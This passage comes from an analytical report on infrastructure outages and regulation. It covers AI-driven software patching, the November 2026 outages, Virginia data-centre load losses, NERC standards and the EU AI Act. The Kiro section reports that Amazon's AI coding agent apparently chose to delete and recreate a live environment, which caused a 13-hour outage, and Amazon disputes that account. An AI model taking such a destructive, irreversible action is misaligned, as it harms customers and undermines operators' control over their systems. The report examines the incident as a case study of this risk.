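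Regulators can also act through permits without waiting for new rules. In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways after recent incidents, calling its cars there an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). If the DMV suspends a company's permit altogether, the company's right to carry passengers lapses automatically. The DMV can use these powers quickly, but it needs some evidence of danger first, and a queue that forms only in a blackout produces no such evidence on ordinary days.

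State lawmakers have gone further than the commission. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 1246 on 30 September 2026. *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*, from the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), summarises the law. Companies will have to let emergency officials shut down or move their cars remotely, send a local technician when officials ask for one, and tell cities when an outage affects their vehicles. They will also have to report their response times to the state every quarter, and cities will be able to sue them.

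The law takes effect in July 2028, and its largest fine, up to $10,000 per vehicle, applies only when a car blocks emergency services for more than 30 minutes after officials have asked for a technician. In the case of the delayed ambulance, city staff called a second time 27 minutes after their first call, still asking when the field team would come. If the team had cleared the car within the next three minutes, Waymo would have avoided that fine even under the new law.

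## Software outages after AI-driven changes, 2025 and 2026

Waymo changed its software within six weeks of the San Francisco power cut. A software fix also affects connected systems, and it can break something that worked before. AI can lead to an outage directly, when an AI tool makes the damaging change, or indirectly, when it finds so many security flaws that people install fixes faster than they can test them. An Amazon outage in December 2025 is the best-known possible example of the direct kind, and some of the American outages of November 2026 were probably of the indirect kind.

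### Kiro and the deleted environment

Kiro is Amazon's AI coding agent, which can write code and carry out actions for its user. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let Kiro change a live system. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported in February 2026 that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the software ran. A 13-hour interruption followed. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the newspaper's findings and Amazon's replies.

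The interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. Amazon says no customer contacted it about the problem. It blames "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls that gave the engineer broader permissions than expected. It also told the trade publication CRN that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that AI's involvement was a coincidence (*AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*). In Amazon's view, any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem.

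Amazon's and the newspaper's accounts both explain why nothing stopped the deletion. The newspaper reports that AWS gave its AI tools the same access as the engineers using them, and that these engineers did not need a second person's approval. It also reports that Kiro chose the deletion. Amazon's published statement does not explain why the deletion was attempted or address whether Kiro chose it.

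They disagree about what would have happened without Kiro. If an engineer with the same access and task would also have deleted the environment, AI's involvement was a coincidence. The session record could largely settle this, because it should show what the engineer asked for, what Kiro proposed and whether anyone approved it. Investigators could then ask how engineers normally do that task by hand.

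Amazon also says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but an increase would be hard to detect. If engineers made one destructive error in 10,000 changes by hand and two in 10,000 with an AI tool, Amazon would need to compare roughly 235,000 changes of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. It may have that many, but its statement gives no figures.

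AWS has since required a second person to review access to live systems. The Decoder sees this as a sign that user error was not the whole explanation, but the requirement is consistent with either explanation, because a reviewer can catch a person's bad plan as well as an AI tool's. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* adds that managers wanted 80 per cent of developers to use Kiro every week. It also mentions a far more serious AWS outage in October 2025, which lasted 15 hours and disrupted Snapchat and Venmo. Amazon traced that outage to a bug in ordinary automation.

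A similar dispute followed in March 2026, when Amazon's shopping website had four severe failures in a week. Fortune (2026) reported that an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor until someone deleted the reference. According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, Amazon says that only one incident involved AI tools, and that the root cause was an engineer acting on inaccurate advice, not faulty AI-written code. If the advice came from an AI tool, as Fortune's coverage indicates, AI still contributed to the failure, but a person made the damaging decision.

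Fortune also reported that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by less experienced colleagues. This could work well while there are few such changes. A reviewer who needs 15 minutes for each can handle 32 in an eight-hour day. If AI tools help produce 60 a day, the reviewer must delay some or skim them. Waymo's remote workers fell behind in a similar way when the cars' requests multiplied.

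### The outages of 11 to 17 November 2026

Microsoft 365, which includes Outlook email and Teams, failed first. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) dates the outage to 11 November, but Microsoft's incident report (2026) gives 12 November. The outage affected 74 countries, according to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026).

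Microsoft traced the failure to a hidden Windows defect on its email gateway servers. The defect, introduced in a July update, did no harm until three ordinary conditions coincided: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved to the email gateways, and North American traffic was at its peak. Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026) puts the reduction in capacity at 14 per cent, enough to raise the load on each remaining server by about 16 per cent. Overloaded servers stopped responding, and the service automatically moved their traffic to others, as happened with the power lines in the earlier example. More than 80 per cent of the affected gateways eventually stopped responding. Microsoft said that AI agents had no part in the failure.

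On Friday 13 November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures across the United States from about 3:30 to 8:15 pm Eastern time. Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* describes how about 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds disrupted radar and radio links at 17 of the FAA's 22 regional control centres. Some radar and radio channels kept working, and all the roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air landed safely. The network recovered once its contractor, L3Harris, blocked two sites, one in Texas and one in Arkansas. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026) reports that the failure disrupted more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers over three days.

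On 30 November, L3Harris (2026) said that two types of router in the network were incompatible, and that replacing a copper circuit with optical fibre had made the problem worse. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which made one of the installed devices, replied that its device had worked exactly as configured (Burke, 2026, *L3Harris Technologies*). Both companies may be right, because two devices can each work as configured and still be incompatible when connected. Neither explanation involves AI or a security patch. Congressional committees scheduled hearings on the failure for 1 and 2 December (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*).

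JPMorgan Chase's systems faltered for hours on Monday 16 November, and customers of other banks reported delays on transactions involving Chase. *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Chase blamed a software bug in its own data centres, while an FBI official traced the trouble to software that Chase had released earlier that day. Neither said whether the release contained security fixes.

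Evidence that AI contributed indirectly to the bank outages came from other sources. In comments for *AI is driving a wave of system patches* (Forlini, 2026), a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked the outages to botched security patches. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a Washington Sun report that bank executives had told Congress the same. The strongest statement came on 24 November, when Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, publicly blamed the rush of AI-related security patching for recent glitches at banks (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). Moynihan was better informed than most, but he also had an interest in presenting the glitches as a by-product of protecting customers.

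Apple's iCloud, App Store and music services faltered on Tuesday 17 November, according to *Patch Me If You Can* (Kuo, 2026). Less is known about this outage than about the others. Grantham-Philips and colleagues group it with failures that seemed to come from updates, security patches or other malfunctions, a category too broad to show whether AI played any part.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence agency, lost a classified internal network the same day. Warner's spokesperson also blamed this on a botched patch. According to the Washington Sun report, which Forlini also cites, the NSA itself told Congress that AI-driven patches were to blame, so this is the clearest case of the indirect route.

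| Outage | AI | Ordinary automation | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, December 2025 | Reportedly chose to delete the environment | Access controls let the deletion through | Set the permissions; let Kiro act |
| Microsoft 365 | No part, according to Microsoft | Moved traffic off failed servers | Released the July update; planned the maintenance |
| FAA | No part in the official explanations | Routers flooded the network | Upgraded the circuit; halted flights |
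| JPMorgan Chase | May have found flaws that the release fixed | Unknown | Released the software |
| Apple | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| NSA | Probably found flaws behind the patching | Unknown | Installed the patches |

Officials repeatedly said that the outages were unrelated. A rush to patch software could still have caused several of them, because outages with a common cause do not have to trigger one another. But the two outages with the fullest explanations, at Microsoft and the FAA, do not fit that explanation. The Microsoft defect had been in place for four months, and the FAA's problem began with network hardware.

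Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, suggested a more direct role for AI, citing an unnamed industry contact's theory that programs which write and fix their own code could overwhelm older systems. In the same interview, however, he called the incidents "all individually unrelated". Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, told Lichtenberg that he shared the contact's intuition and doubted that the companies were fully candid. He said that outside researchers might be able to investigate the failures using public logs.

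### Why more fixes mean more outages

The proposed explanation for the outages starts with AI models that find security flaws quickly and cheaply. Attackers can use the same models, so companies hurry to fix the flaws. *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to the security firm Qualys. Anthropic says that its Claude Mythos model alone has found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities.

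Testing has not grown at the same pace. Yuval Itzchakov, the technology chief of a security company, told The Straits Times that emergency patches go into core systems within hours, often without a full cycle of tests. He said these patches change components on which everything else depends. Bank of America has hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in fixing flaws that Mythos exposed. But Kalle Lyytinen, a professor at Case Western Reserve University, says in *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages* (Kitson, 2026) that companies are cutting the staff who maintain their systems and understand how the parts fit together.

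Even if the quality of each fix stays the same, installing more of them raises the risk. Suppose each fix has a 0.1 per cent chance of breaking something, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* fixes breaks something is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

which is about 1 per cent for 10 fixes and 63 per cent for 1,000. A team that installed 10 fixes a month could work for years without an outage and conclude that its testing was good enough. At 1,000 a month, the same testing would cause an average of one breakage every month.

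In practice, some fixes share a weakness, such as a faulty installer, so they work or fail together. Suppose the 1,000 fixes come in 100 bundles of ten, and a bad bundle breaks ten things at once. If each fix still has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing, the chance of any breakage falls to about 10 per cent. The average number of breakages is still one, so outages are rarer but each outage is ten times as large.

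Fixes can also clash, even when each works well alone. Ten fixes form 45 pairs, while 1,000 form 499,500. If one pair in a million clashes, ten fixes carry almost no extra risk, but 1,000 have about a 39 per cent chance of at least one clash. This raises the total risk from 63 per cent, for individual fixes alone, to about 78 per cent. Doubling the number of fixes roughly doubles the expected number of individual failures and quadruples that of clashes.

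Testing each fix alone cannot find these clashes. A software company can test its own fixes together, but it cannot try every combination of other companies' products that its customers use. Clashes can be missed even without a rush. L3Harris said the incompatibility involving the FAA's routers had escaped years of testing.

### Whether the outages were avoidable

Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that the outages were "a failure of implementation". He said an AI tool can find a flaw in seconds without identifying what else the fix will break, and the person who approves the patch sees only a recommendation, without seeing which systems the patch affects. On this view, companies could have avoided the outages by mapping how their systems depend on one another and testing patches more carefully before installing them.

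Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance considers the disruption a necessary phase. He expects the number of newly found flaws to peak and then fall as companies repair the underlying software. He compares the repairs to closing a bridge to fix a crack, which is disruptive but much better than a collapse.

The bridge comparison supports planned downtime better than what happened in November. Engineers announce a bridge closure and redirect traffic, whereas a failed patch shuts down a service without warning. Steinhauer is probably right that most of the fixes were needed, but companies may not have had to install so many at once. His forecast of a peak is also uncertain. According to Tangermann, Nathan Calvin of the AI policy group Encode expects the race between attackers and defenders to continue as models improve.

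The case for patching fast is still strong. Attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw, then exploit it on any system that hasn't installed the fix. Data theft is also usually harder to undo than an outage, because nobody can recall stolen data.

A company should test a security fix before installing it if testing saves more money on average than the delay costs. Suppose a week of tests cuts the chance that a fix causes a $1 million outage from 0.1 to 0.02 per cent, which saves $800 on average. A breach would cost $50 million. If attackers are using the flaw and the chance of a breach is 0.001 per cent a day, waiting a week costs $3,500 on average, so the company should install the fix immediately. If nobody is using the flaw and the chance is a tenth as high, waiting costs $350, so the company should test first.

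Most flaws resemble the second case. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,000 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in 2026, of which attackers were known to have exploited 1,363, or about 1.4 per cent. He argues that defenders should work out which flaws need attention first. That is difficult because attackers may start using a flaw tomorrow, especially if AI helps them build an attack, and known cases understate the true number. The figures therefore support rushing some fixes, but not all of them.

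### Staged release and rollback

Engineers have long used staged release to limit the damage from a bad change. They install each change on a small share of machines, watch for errors, and move on to a larger share only if the change is working properly. A company with 10,000 servers might start with 100, then go to 1,000, then 5,000, then all of them. If the change crashes every server in the first group, the company loses 100 servers instead of 10,000.

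Staging is worse at catching rarer faults. If a change crashes one server in 1,000, the first 100 servers have a 90 per cent chance of showing no problem, and the first 1,000 have a 37 per cent chance. A fault this rare would crash only about ten of the 10,000 servers, so missing it does limited harm.

Faults are especially dangerous when they stay hidden through every stage of a release and then appear everywhere at once. Microsoft's July defect caused trouble only under high load, so a staged release during a quiet period would not have revealed it. Engineers can look for such faults by deliberately overloading the first group of machines, but they have to think of the right conditions to test.

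A small first stage also protects the rest of a system only if engineers can isolate it. The FAA failure followed the upgrade of a single telecom circuit, yet the flood of messages reached most of the country's regional control centres. The circuit was on the same network as everything else, so engineers could not judge how many sites were at risk from the number upgraded.

Rollback means returning to the previous version when a change goes wrong. It works best when engineers keep the old version ready and have practised the switch. Software can also trigger it automatically when errors exceed a set level. Rollback also depends on finding the change responsible. If one of 1,000 changes made in a night causes a failure, engineers who remove half of the remaining changes at a time need about ten tests to find it. With a batch of 50, they need about six tests, and each is likely to disturb less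 of the system.

Some changes are hard to reverse. Rolling back a security fix reopens the flaw, and months of later changes may depend on an old update such as Microsoft's. A deleted environment can't be restored unless someone has kept a copy. That is a good reason to require a person's approval for deletions, even when an AI tool is allowed to make other changes on its own.

Staging also gives attackers more time, so any rule that limited the speed of changes would need an exception for attacks that have already begun. In those cases, engineers can shorten each stage from a day to an hour, or switch off the vulnerable function while they test the full repair. The FAA took the second approach with its network fault, disabling the broadcast function on the routers where the flood began and on about 60 similar ones while L3Harris asked the manufacturer for a permanent software change.

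## Data centres that drop off the grid, and the regulator's response

A data centre can disturb a power grid even when its own software is working normally. At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, dozens of data centres in Virginia switched to backup batteries and generators after a fault on a nearby power line. The grid suddenly lost about 1,500 MW of demand, which its operators had not expected.

Conventional protection equipment in the data centres disconnected the load according to settings people had chosen, staff later reconnected much of it by hand, and AI made none of these decisions.

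### Six faults in 82 seconds

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is the not-for-profit body that writes and enforces reliability standards for the grid. Its *Incident Review* traces the event to a fault that began when a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line. Relays disconnected the line within a fraction of a second, as they should have.

Many faults on power lines are brief, so automatic controls usually reconnect a line in case the fault has gone. This line's controls reconnected it three times from each end. The fault was permanent, so every attempt caused another short circuit, and the relays disconnected the line again. The area had six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Each time, the voltage fell to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal for 42 to 66 milliseconds.

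Data centres protect their computers from voltage dips with uninterruptible power supplies (UPS). A typical battery UPS takes over immediately and returns the load to the grid once the voltage recovers. Some sites instead use a flywheel that supplies power while a diesel engine starts, and staff at these sites usually have to return the load to the grid by hand.

Many of the data centres also counted dips. A typical setting switched the site to backup power after three dips within a minute and kept it there until someone reconnected it. Slides from NERC's *Incident Review* (2025) call this the "3 strikes you're out" approach. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW left the grid at that moment and stayed off for hours.

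The times of the dips show how the line's controls and the counters worked against each other. If the controls had waited 45 seconds longer before the second round of attempts, and kept the later intervals the same, no three dips would have fallen within a minute, so a counter with the typical setting would not have disconnected anything. However, restoring the line after a brief fault would have taken longer.

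With less demand to supply, the generators sped up, and the grid's frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz before settling in about four minutes. As in Spain, the voltage rose on the lightly loaded lines, reaching 107 per cent of normal. Operators brought it down by switching off capacitor banks, which help hold the voltage up. Neither rise was dangerous. The return of so much load could have caused a sudden shortage of generation, but reconnection went smoothly that day.

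### Larger losses in 2025 and 2026

PJM, the region's grid operator, reports a similar loss of about 1,500 MW in the same part of Virginia on 17 February 2025. NERC counted two data-centre losses above 1,000 MW in 2025 and many above 100 MW, according to *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a commentary in POWER Magazine. Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, wrote it in his own name.

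The largest disconnection of data centres so far began at 7:56 am on 22 July 2026, when a mechanical failure took a 230 kV line in northern Virginia out of service. Data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power. The voltage rose, and in response data centres drawing another 1,099 MW disconnected. Total demand on PJM's grid fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, a drop slightly smaller than the two disconnections combined. Operators cut generation and lowered the voltage, bringing the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes, where the rules allow 30.

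The first wave of disconnections was a common-cause failure, which then triggered the second wave in a cascade. A planner who considered only the sites sensitive to low voltage would have missed more than a quarter of the load that disconnected.

### Power swings from AI training

AI training creates a separate problem, because the data centre's power draw swings while it stays connected to the grid. Tens of thousands of chips work through one phase of the training together, then pause to combine their results. *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks* (Behr, 2026) reports NERC's warning that a large site's demand can fall by 300 MW in moments during this pause, then rise just as suddenly.

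People start the training job, and ordinary software, not the model being trained, controls when the chips calculate and when they wait.

A 300 MW swing is much smaller than the losses in Virginia, but it is part of normal operation. If a job paused once a minute, the grid would absorb 1,440 such swings a day. Julia Matevosyan, chief engineer of the Energy Systems Integration Group, a non-profit research association, told Behr that disturbances could set off oscillations that damage the turbine shafts of nearby power stations. She said nobody has a good understanding of how much the shafts can withstand.

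Fifty scientists from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a paper documenting the risk from swings in data centres' power demand. Nvidia says its newer Blackwell systems can smooth out these swings. That should help at sites that have them, but it would not stop a data centre from switching to backup power after a fault.

### Why grid planners did not foresee the losses

Planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station, but not for the loss of this much demand. An ordinary N-1 check on the faulty line would have treated the data centres as steady loads, even though their protection equipment can disconnect them from the grid within milliseconds.

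Even when a model lets data centres disconnect, its accuracy depends on its settings. According to Savalia, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, tells planners who lack reliable data to assume that a data centre disconnects when the voltage stays below 75 per cent of normal for 20 milliseconds, and stays disconnected for the rest of the simulation. Under that assumption, the first dip of July 2024 would have disconnected every data centre in the affected area. NERC gives the example of a relay that trips after the voltage has been below 85 per cent for 30 seconds. With that setting, none of the six dips would have disconnected any data centres. Because neither setting depends on the number of dips, a model using either one would not have predicted that most of the lasting loss would come with the third dip.

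Planners lacked a simple piece of information, which was when each data centre would switch to backup power. Suppose 40 data centres of 50 MW each are close enough to a line to be affected by its faults, and 25 of them switch to backup after three voltage dips in a minute. A planner who knew this could calculate that the line's reconnection attempts might remove 1,250 MW of demand for hours. But the settings were on the customers' equipment, and planners had no general right to see them.

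Grid companies also lacked instruments at many sites to record what happened. NERC worked out the cause by talking to the data centres' owners. Eight months after the event, slides from NERC's *Incident Review* (2025) still listed the need to understand how every facility responds to a disturbance.

This type of failure was not new, however. An official at PJM pointed out that wind and solar plants had once disconnected during minor disturbances for the same reason, and that PJM had adopted voluntary guidelines for them in 2019. Planners could have asked whether large customers' electronics might behave the same way, though they would have needed the customers' settings to estimate the size of the loss.

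### From an incident review to a federal order

NERC's standards bind only the organisations on its register, such as companies that own, plan or operate the transmission grid. The register does not include their customers. States, rather than federal bodies, have traditionally regulated electricity customers (Marshall, 2026, *AI boom sparks rare warning of 'significant risks' to grid*). NERC could therefore tell a grid company to study a data centre, but could not order the data centre to hand over its settings.

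| Date | Step | Who had to do what |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | NERC's incident review | Nobody; it suggested studies and better models |
| September 2025 | Level 2 alert | Grid companies had to reply; acting on it was voluntary |
| Early 2026 | NERC white paper | Nobody; it warned that enforceable standards might be necessary |
| 4 May 2026 | Level 3 alert | Grid companies had to acknowledge it by 11 May and report by 3 August; acting on it was voluntary |
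| 16 July 2026 | Federal order | NERC had to file standards by 31 December |

The replies to the Level 2 alert showed that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for data centres. The American Public Power Association reports that these replies and the white paper led NERC to prepare a stronger alert, while a team began drafting binding standards in March 2026.

Level 3 is NERC's highest alert level, and NERC had used it only twice before. Recipients had to answer 33 questions, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026), but faced no penalty if they took none of the recommended actions. The text of the alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), asks grid companies to do seven things:

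1. Collect data from each data centre and model it separately from other industry. The data include its UPS and protection settings, how fast its demand can change, when it reconnects and what it uses its computers for.
2. Study how much more of this load an area can take before it becomes unstable, and which faults could remove a dangerous amount.
3. Repeat the safety studies when a site grows, changes its settings or switches to a very different use, such as from cryptocurrency mining to AI training.
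4. Test each site before it enters service, if possible with the computers running and the voltage 10 per cent above and below normal.
5. Make sure that ordinary faults do not cut the supply to data centres, and obtain the settings needed to check this.
6. Install recorders that capture how each site behaves during a disturbance.
7. Set up direct communication with data centres for planned work and emergencies.

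The fifth action is weaker than it looks because its main requirement excludes load that customers disconnect themselves, which was all of the load lost in July 2024. For that load, the regulator's alert only asks transmission owners to work with data centres "where possible" on staying connected.

The first action helps grid companies get the data by making it a condition of connection. This should work well for new data centres, which need a connection to use grid power. Sites that are already connected have less reason to cooperate.

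The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards, decided that voluntary timetables were not certain enough. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) ordered NERC to file a first set of standards by the end of the year and a plan for the second set by 1 March 2027. FERC also expects rules for putting data centres on NERC's register by the end of 2026. Six days after the order, data centres in Virginia dropped 3,800 MW of load from the grid.

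### The draft standards in December 2026

The draft standards place duties directly on data centres, AI facilities and cryptocurrency miners. NERC (2026) lists three new standards, which cover connection studies and modelling data, operating data and communications, and coordinating protection settings and recording disturbances. Planners would no longer have to rely on connection contracts to get this information.

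NERC's standards passed their final industry ballot in October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). In November, NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to FERC (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). NERC's standards will become enforceable only if FERC approves them.

NERC's standards will not cover every site. NERC first proposed to register sites of 20 MW or more connected at 60 kV or above. Ampyx Cyber's *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026) reports that NERC raised both thresholds in August. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that the version that passed the ballot applies from 50 MW and 100 kV. Thirty sites of 49 MW would each fall below the threshold, but if they shared settings, they could together drop 1,470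 MW of load from the grid, almost as much as in July 2024.

The first set of standards also leaves out "ride-through" requirements, which specify which disturbances a data centre must withstand without disconnecting. PJM expects these in NERC's 2027 standards. Until then, a planner might know that a fault will disconnect 3,000 MW of data centre load but have no NERC standard that requires the data centres to stay connected.

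Regional rules may close this gap sooner. ERCOT's ride-through requirements took effect in Texas on 1 August 2026. PJM (2026) has proposed requirements that cover voltage, frequency and how a site's demand must recover after a fault. Under its September draft, data centres already operating or far enough along in development would have until 1 November 2027 to comply, or until a year after they start commercial operation if that is later. PJM could demand earlier compliance from a site that was contributing to instability.

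### Objections from the data-centre industry

Savalia accepts that riding through faults is expensive. It lets disturbances reach further into a building full of costly equipment, and some sites would need design changes that take years. Other sites cannot do it with their current equipment. The existing settings make sense for the owner, because switching to batteries costs almost nothing, while losing a rack of computers can cost a great deal.

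That calculation leaves out the downstream effects that fall on generators and grid operators. Savalia still thinks data centres have their own reasons to change. Each large loss strengthens the case against new data centres and makes it harder for the industry to promise flexible demand in return for faster connections. He recommends removing the counters that keep sites off the grid for hours. This would probably cost much less than rebuilding power systems, and would have addressed most of the lasting loss in July 2024.

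The Data Center Coalition, which represents the industry, has asked NERC not to single out one type of customer. It has a point, since NERC mentions similar losses of demand from oil and gas sites in its review, and the new standards do not cover those sites. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, replies that generators already have to meet comparable standards. Data centres are also growing much faster than most other customers and tend to cluster.

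Planners want data that can be commercially sensitive, such as a site's expansion schedule and how much of the site will be used to train AI, which raises concerns about confidentiality. Behr reports that some data centres do not share enough information even about their switches to backup power. NERC says it will protect confidential information and anonymise its report to FERC on the alert. Protected disclosure seems reasonable, since planners need the details to run simulations and the public does not. Savalia adds that grid companies should also disclose more. An engineer cannot set a counter to suit a line's reconnection attempts without knowing when they will occur.

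The industry has also questioned whether the evidence justifies moving so quickly. In May 2026 the coalition told Marshall that better communication had greatly reduced such events in Virginia, and in some cases eliminated them. The record loss in July undermined that argument.

Some also worry that strict rules will delay construction. Cooper (2026) argues in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* that the Texas rules have not slowed the market. However, he runs ON.energy, an energy storage company that could benefit from such rules, and the first data centres built to the Texas standard had not yet come online when he wrote in November. Delaying the rules is also risky. Between July 2024 and July 2026, while the duties still fell on grid companies, the largest sudden loss of data-centre demand in Virginia grew about two and a half times.

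## What current law requires of AI in critical infrastructure

NERC's new standards would apply to a large data centre whatever software it runs, while the European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for an AI system according to its purpose. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, call the Act the world's first comprehensive and binding legal framework for AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has drafted guidelines on which systems count as high-risk under the Act. Two American texts are less demanding: Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025, and the guidance on AI in industrial control systems that CISA, its Australian counterpart and seven other agencies issued in December 2025.

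| Text | Status in December 2026 | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Binding, but not applicable to infrastructure until 2 December 2027 | Risk management, robustness, human oversight, monitoring, incident reports |
| Commission's draft guidelines | Advice | Nothing new; they interpret the Act |
| Montana's act | Binding in one state | A risk-management policy |
| Joint guidance | Advice | Testing, human oversight, a way to run the plant without AI |

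### Which systems count as high-risk

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses. Its second point covers AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, redefined "safety component". A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system used only to improve performance, efficiency or convenience qualifies only if its failure would endanger health and safety.

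The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published two months before the amendments, are narrower. They classify an AI system in critical infrastructure as high-risk only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity and its user is a "critical entity", an operator that a member state has designated as essential under a 2022 directive. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) points out that the same system would fall outside the rules if an operator without that designation used it.

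If a designated water company uses a model to monitor the pressure in a main and warn staff before the pipe bursts, that model is high-risk under both texts. The draft guidelines give an AI pressure sensor as an example.

The company uses a second model to run its pumps when electricity is cheapest. If a separate relief valve limits the pressure whatever the model does, a bad schedule only wastes money, so the model is not high-risk. Without that valve, a bad schedule could burst the main, and the model would be high-risk under the July amendments, even though the company bought it only to save money. Under the draft guidelines, however, it would probably not be high-risk, because they exclude systems that optimise cost and protect nothing themselves.

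The amendments should prevail. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), the general part of the same draft, says that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the seller must classify the model before selling it and may not know which customers have a relief valve.

Both versions of the test focus on failure or on protection, so they miss harm from systems that work as intended. Suppose 200 water companies each have a faultless optimiser that moves 5 MW of pumping into the same cheap hour. Together they add 1,000 MW to the grid's load, as the home chargers did in the earlier example, but no model has failed and none counts as high-risk.

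The draft guidelines give the example of an AI system that forecasts imbalances on the grid. A fault in the system misleads other companies, which could affect the stability of the grid and the supply of electricity. The European Commission would still not class the system as high-risk, because it has no direct link to the harm. Under the amended Act, someone could argue that the system's failure endangers health and safety, since a blackout can kill, but the argument depends on several steps that a court might consider too remote.

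Some of the draft's other examples are hard to reconcile. It classifies a system that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability as high-risk, but not one that warns the control room of an impending outage, because the warning is only one precaution among several. An operator could easily describe the same software as doing either.

### When the rules start to apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The July regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties on monitoring and incident reporting still start on the original date, but they concern high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply until December 2027.

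Systems already in use by then are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption covers the whole model line, not just the units already sold. If a supplier sells one unit of a pump controller in November 2027, a private water company could install an identical unit in 2035 without any of the new duties applying. The regulation does not specify whether retraining a model on new data counts as changing its design, which matters for controllers that retrain every day.

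### Whether the duties reach other companies' systems

Most of the duties fall on the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and fewer fall on the deployer, which uses it. Providers of infrastructure systems check their own compliance, without an outside assessor, and register the systems nationally instead of in the EU's public database. A company that depends on a neighbour's AI system therefore can't look it up there. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

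**Risk management.** Article 9 requires the provider to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and repeat the process throughout the system's life. It does not limit these risks to the deployer's own staff and customers. A provider that sells the same scheduler to 50 water companies can foresee that all 50 will react to the same price, and could design the scheduler to stagger their pumping.

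However, Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by giving users technical information. If 50 providers each sell to one company, none of them controls the combined effect of their systems or has the data to predict it. The article therefore plausibly covers common-cause failures within one product line, but hardly covers interactions between rival products.

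**Robustness.** Article 15 requires a system to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from its interaction with people or other systems. This can also protect other companies, because a controller that stays steady when a neighbour's data feed fails will not pass the disturbance on. But the duty's main purpose is to protect the AI system from its surroundings. The data centres in Virginia were very robust in this sense, yet their switch to backup power disturbed the grid.

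Article 15 also covers feedback loops, but only in systems that keep learning after sale and whose biased outputs could affect later inputs. That might include a lender's model that retrains on defaults it helped to cause, but not a fixed model whose forecasts move a market.

**Monitoring after sale.** Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use, including, where relevant, how it interacts with other AI systems. This is the Act's clearest reference to effects between systems. However, the provider has no right to data from companies that are not its customers. The article also mentions interaction only with other AI systems, whereas ordinary relays and protection settings caused most of the damage in the Iberian blackout and the Virginia disconnections. The European Union has told the Commission to publish guidance and a template for monitoring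 plans by 2 September 2027, which could cover both issues.

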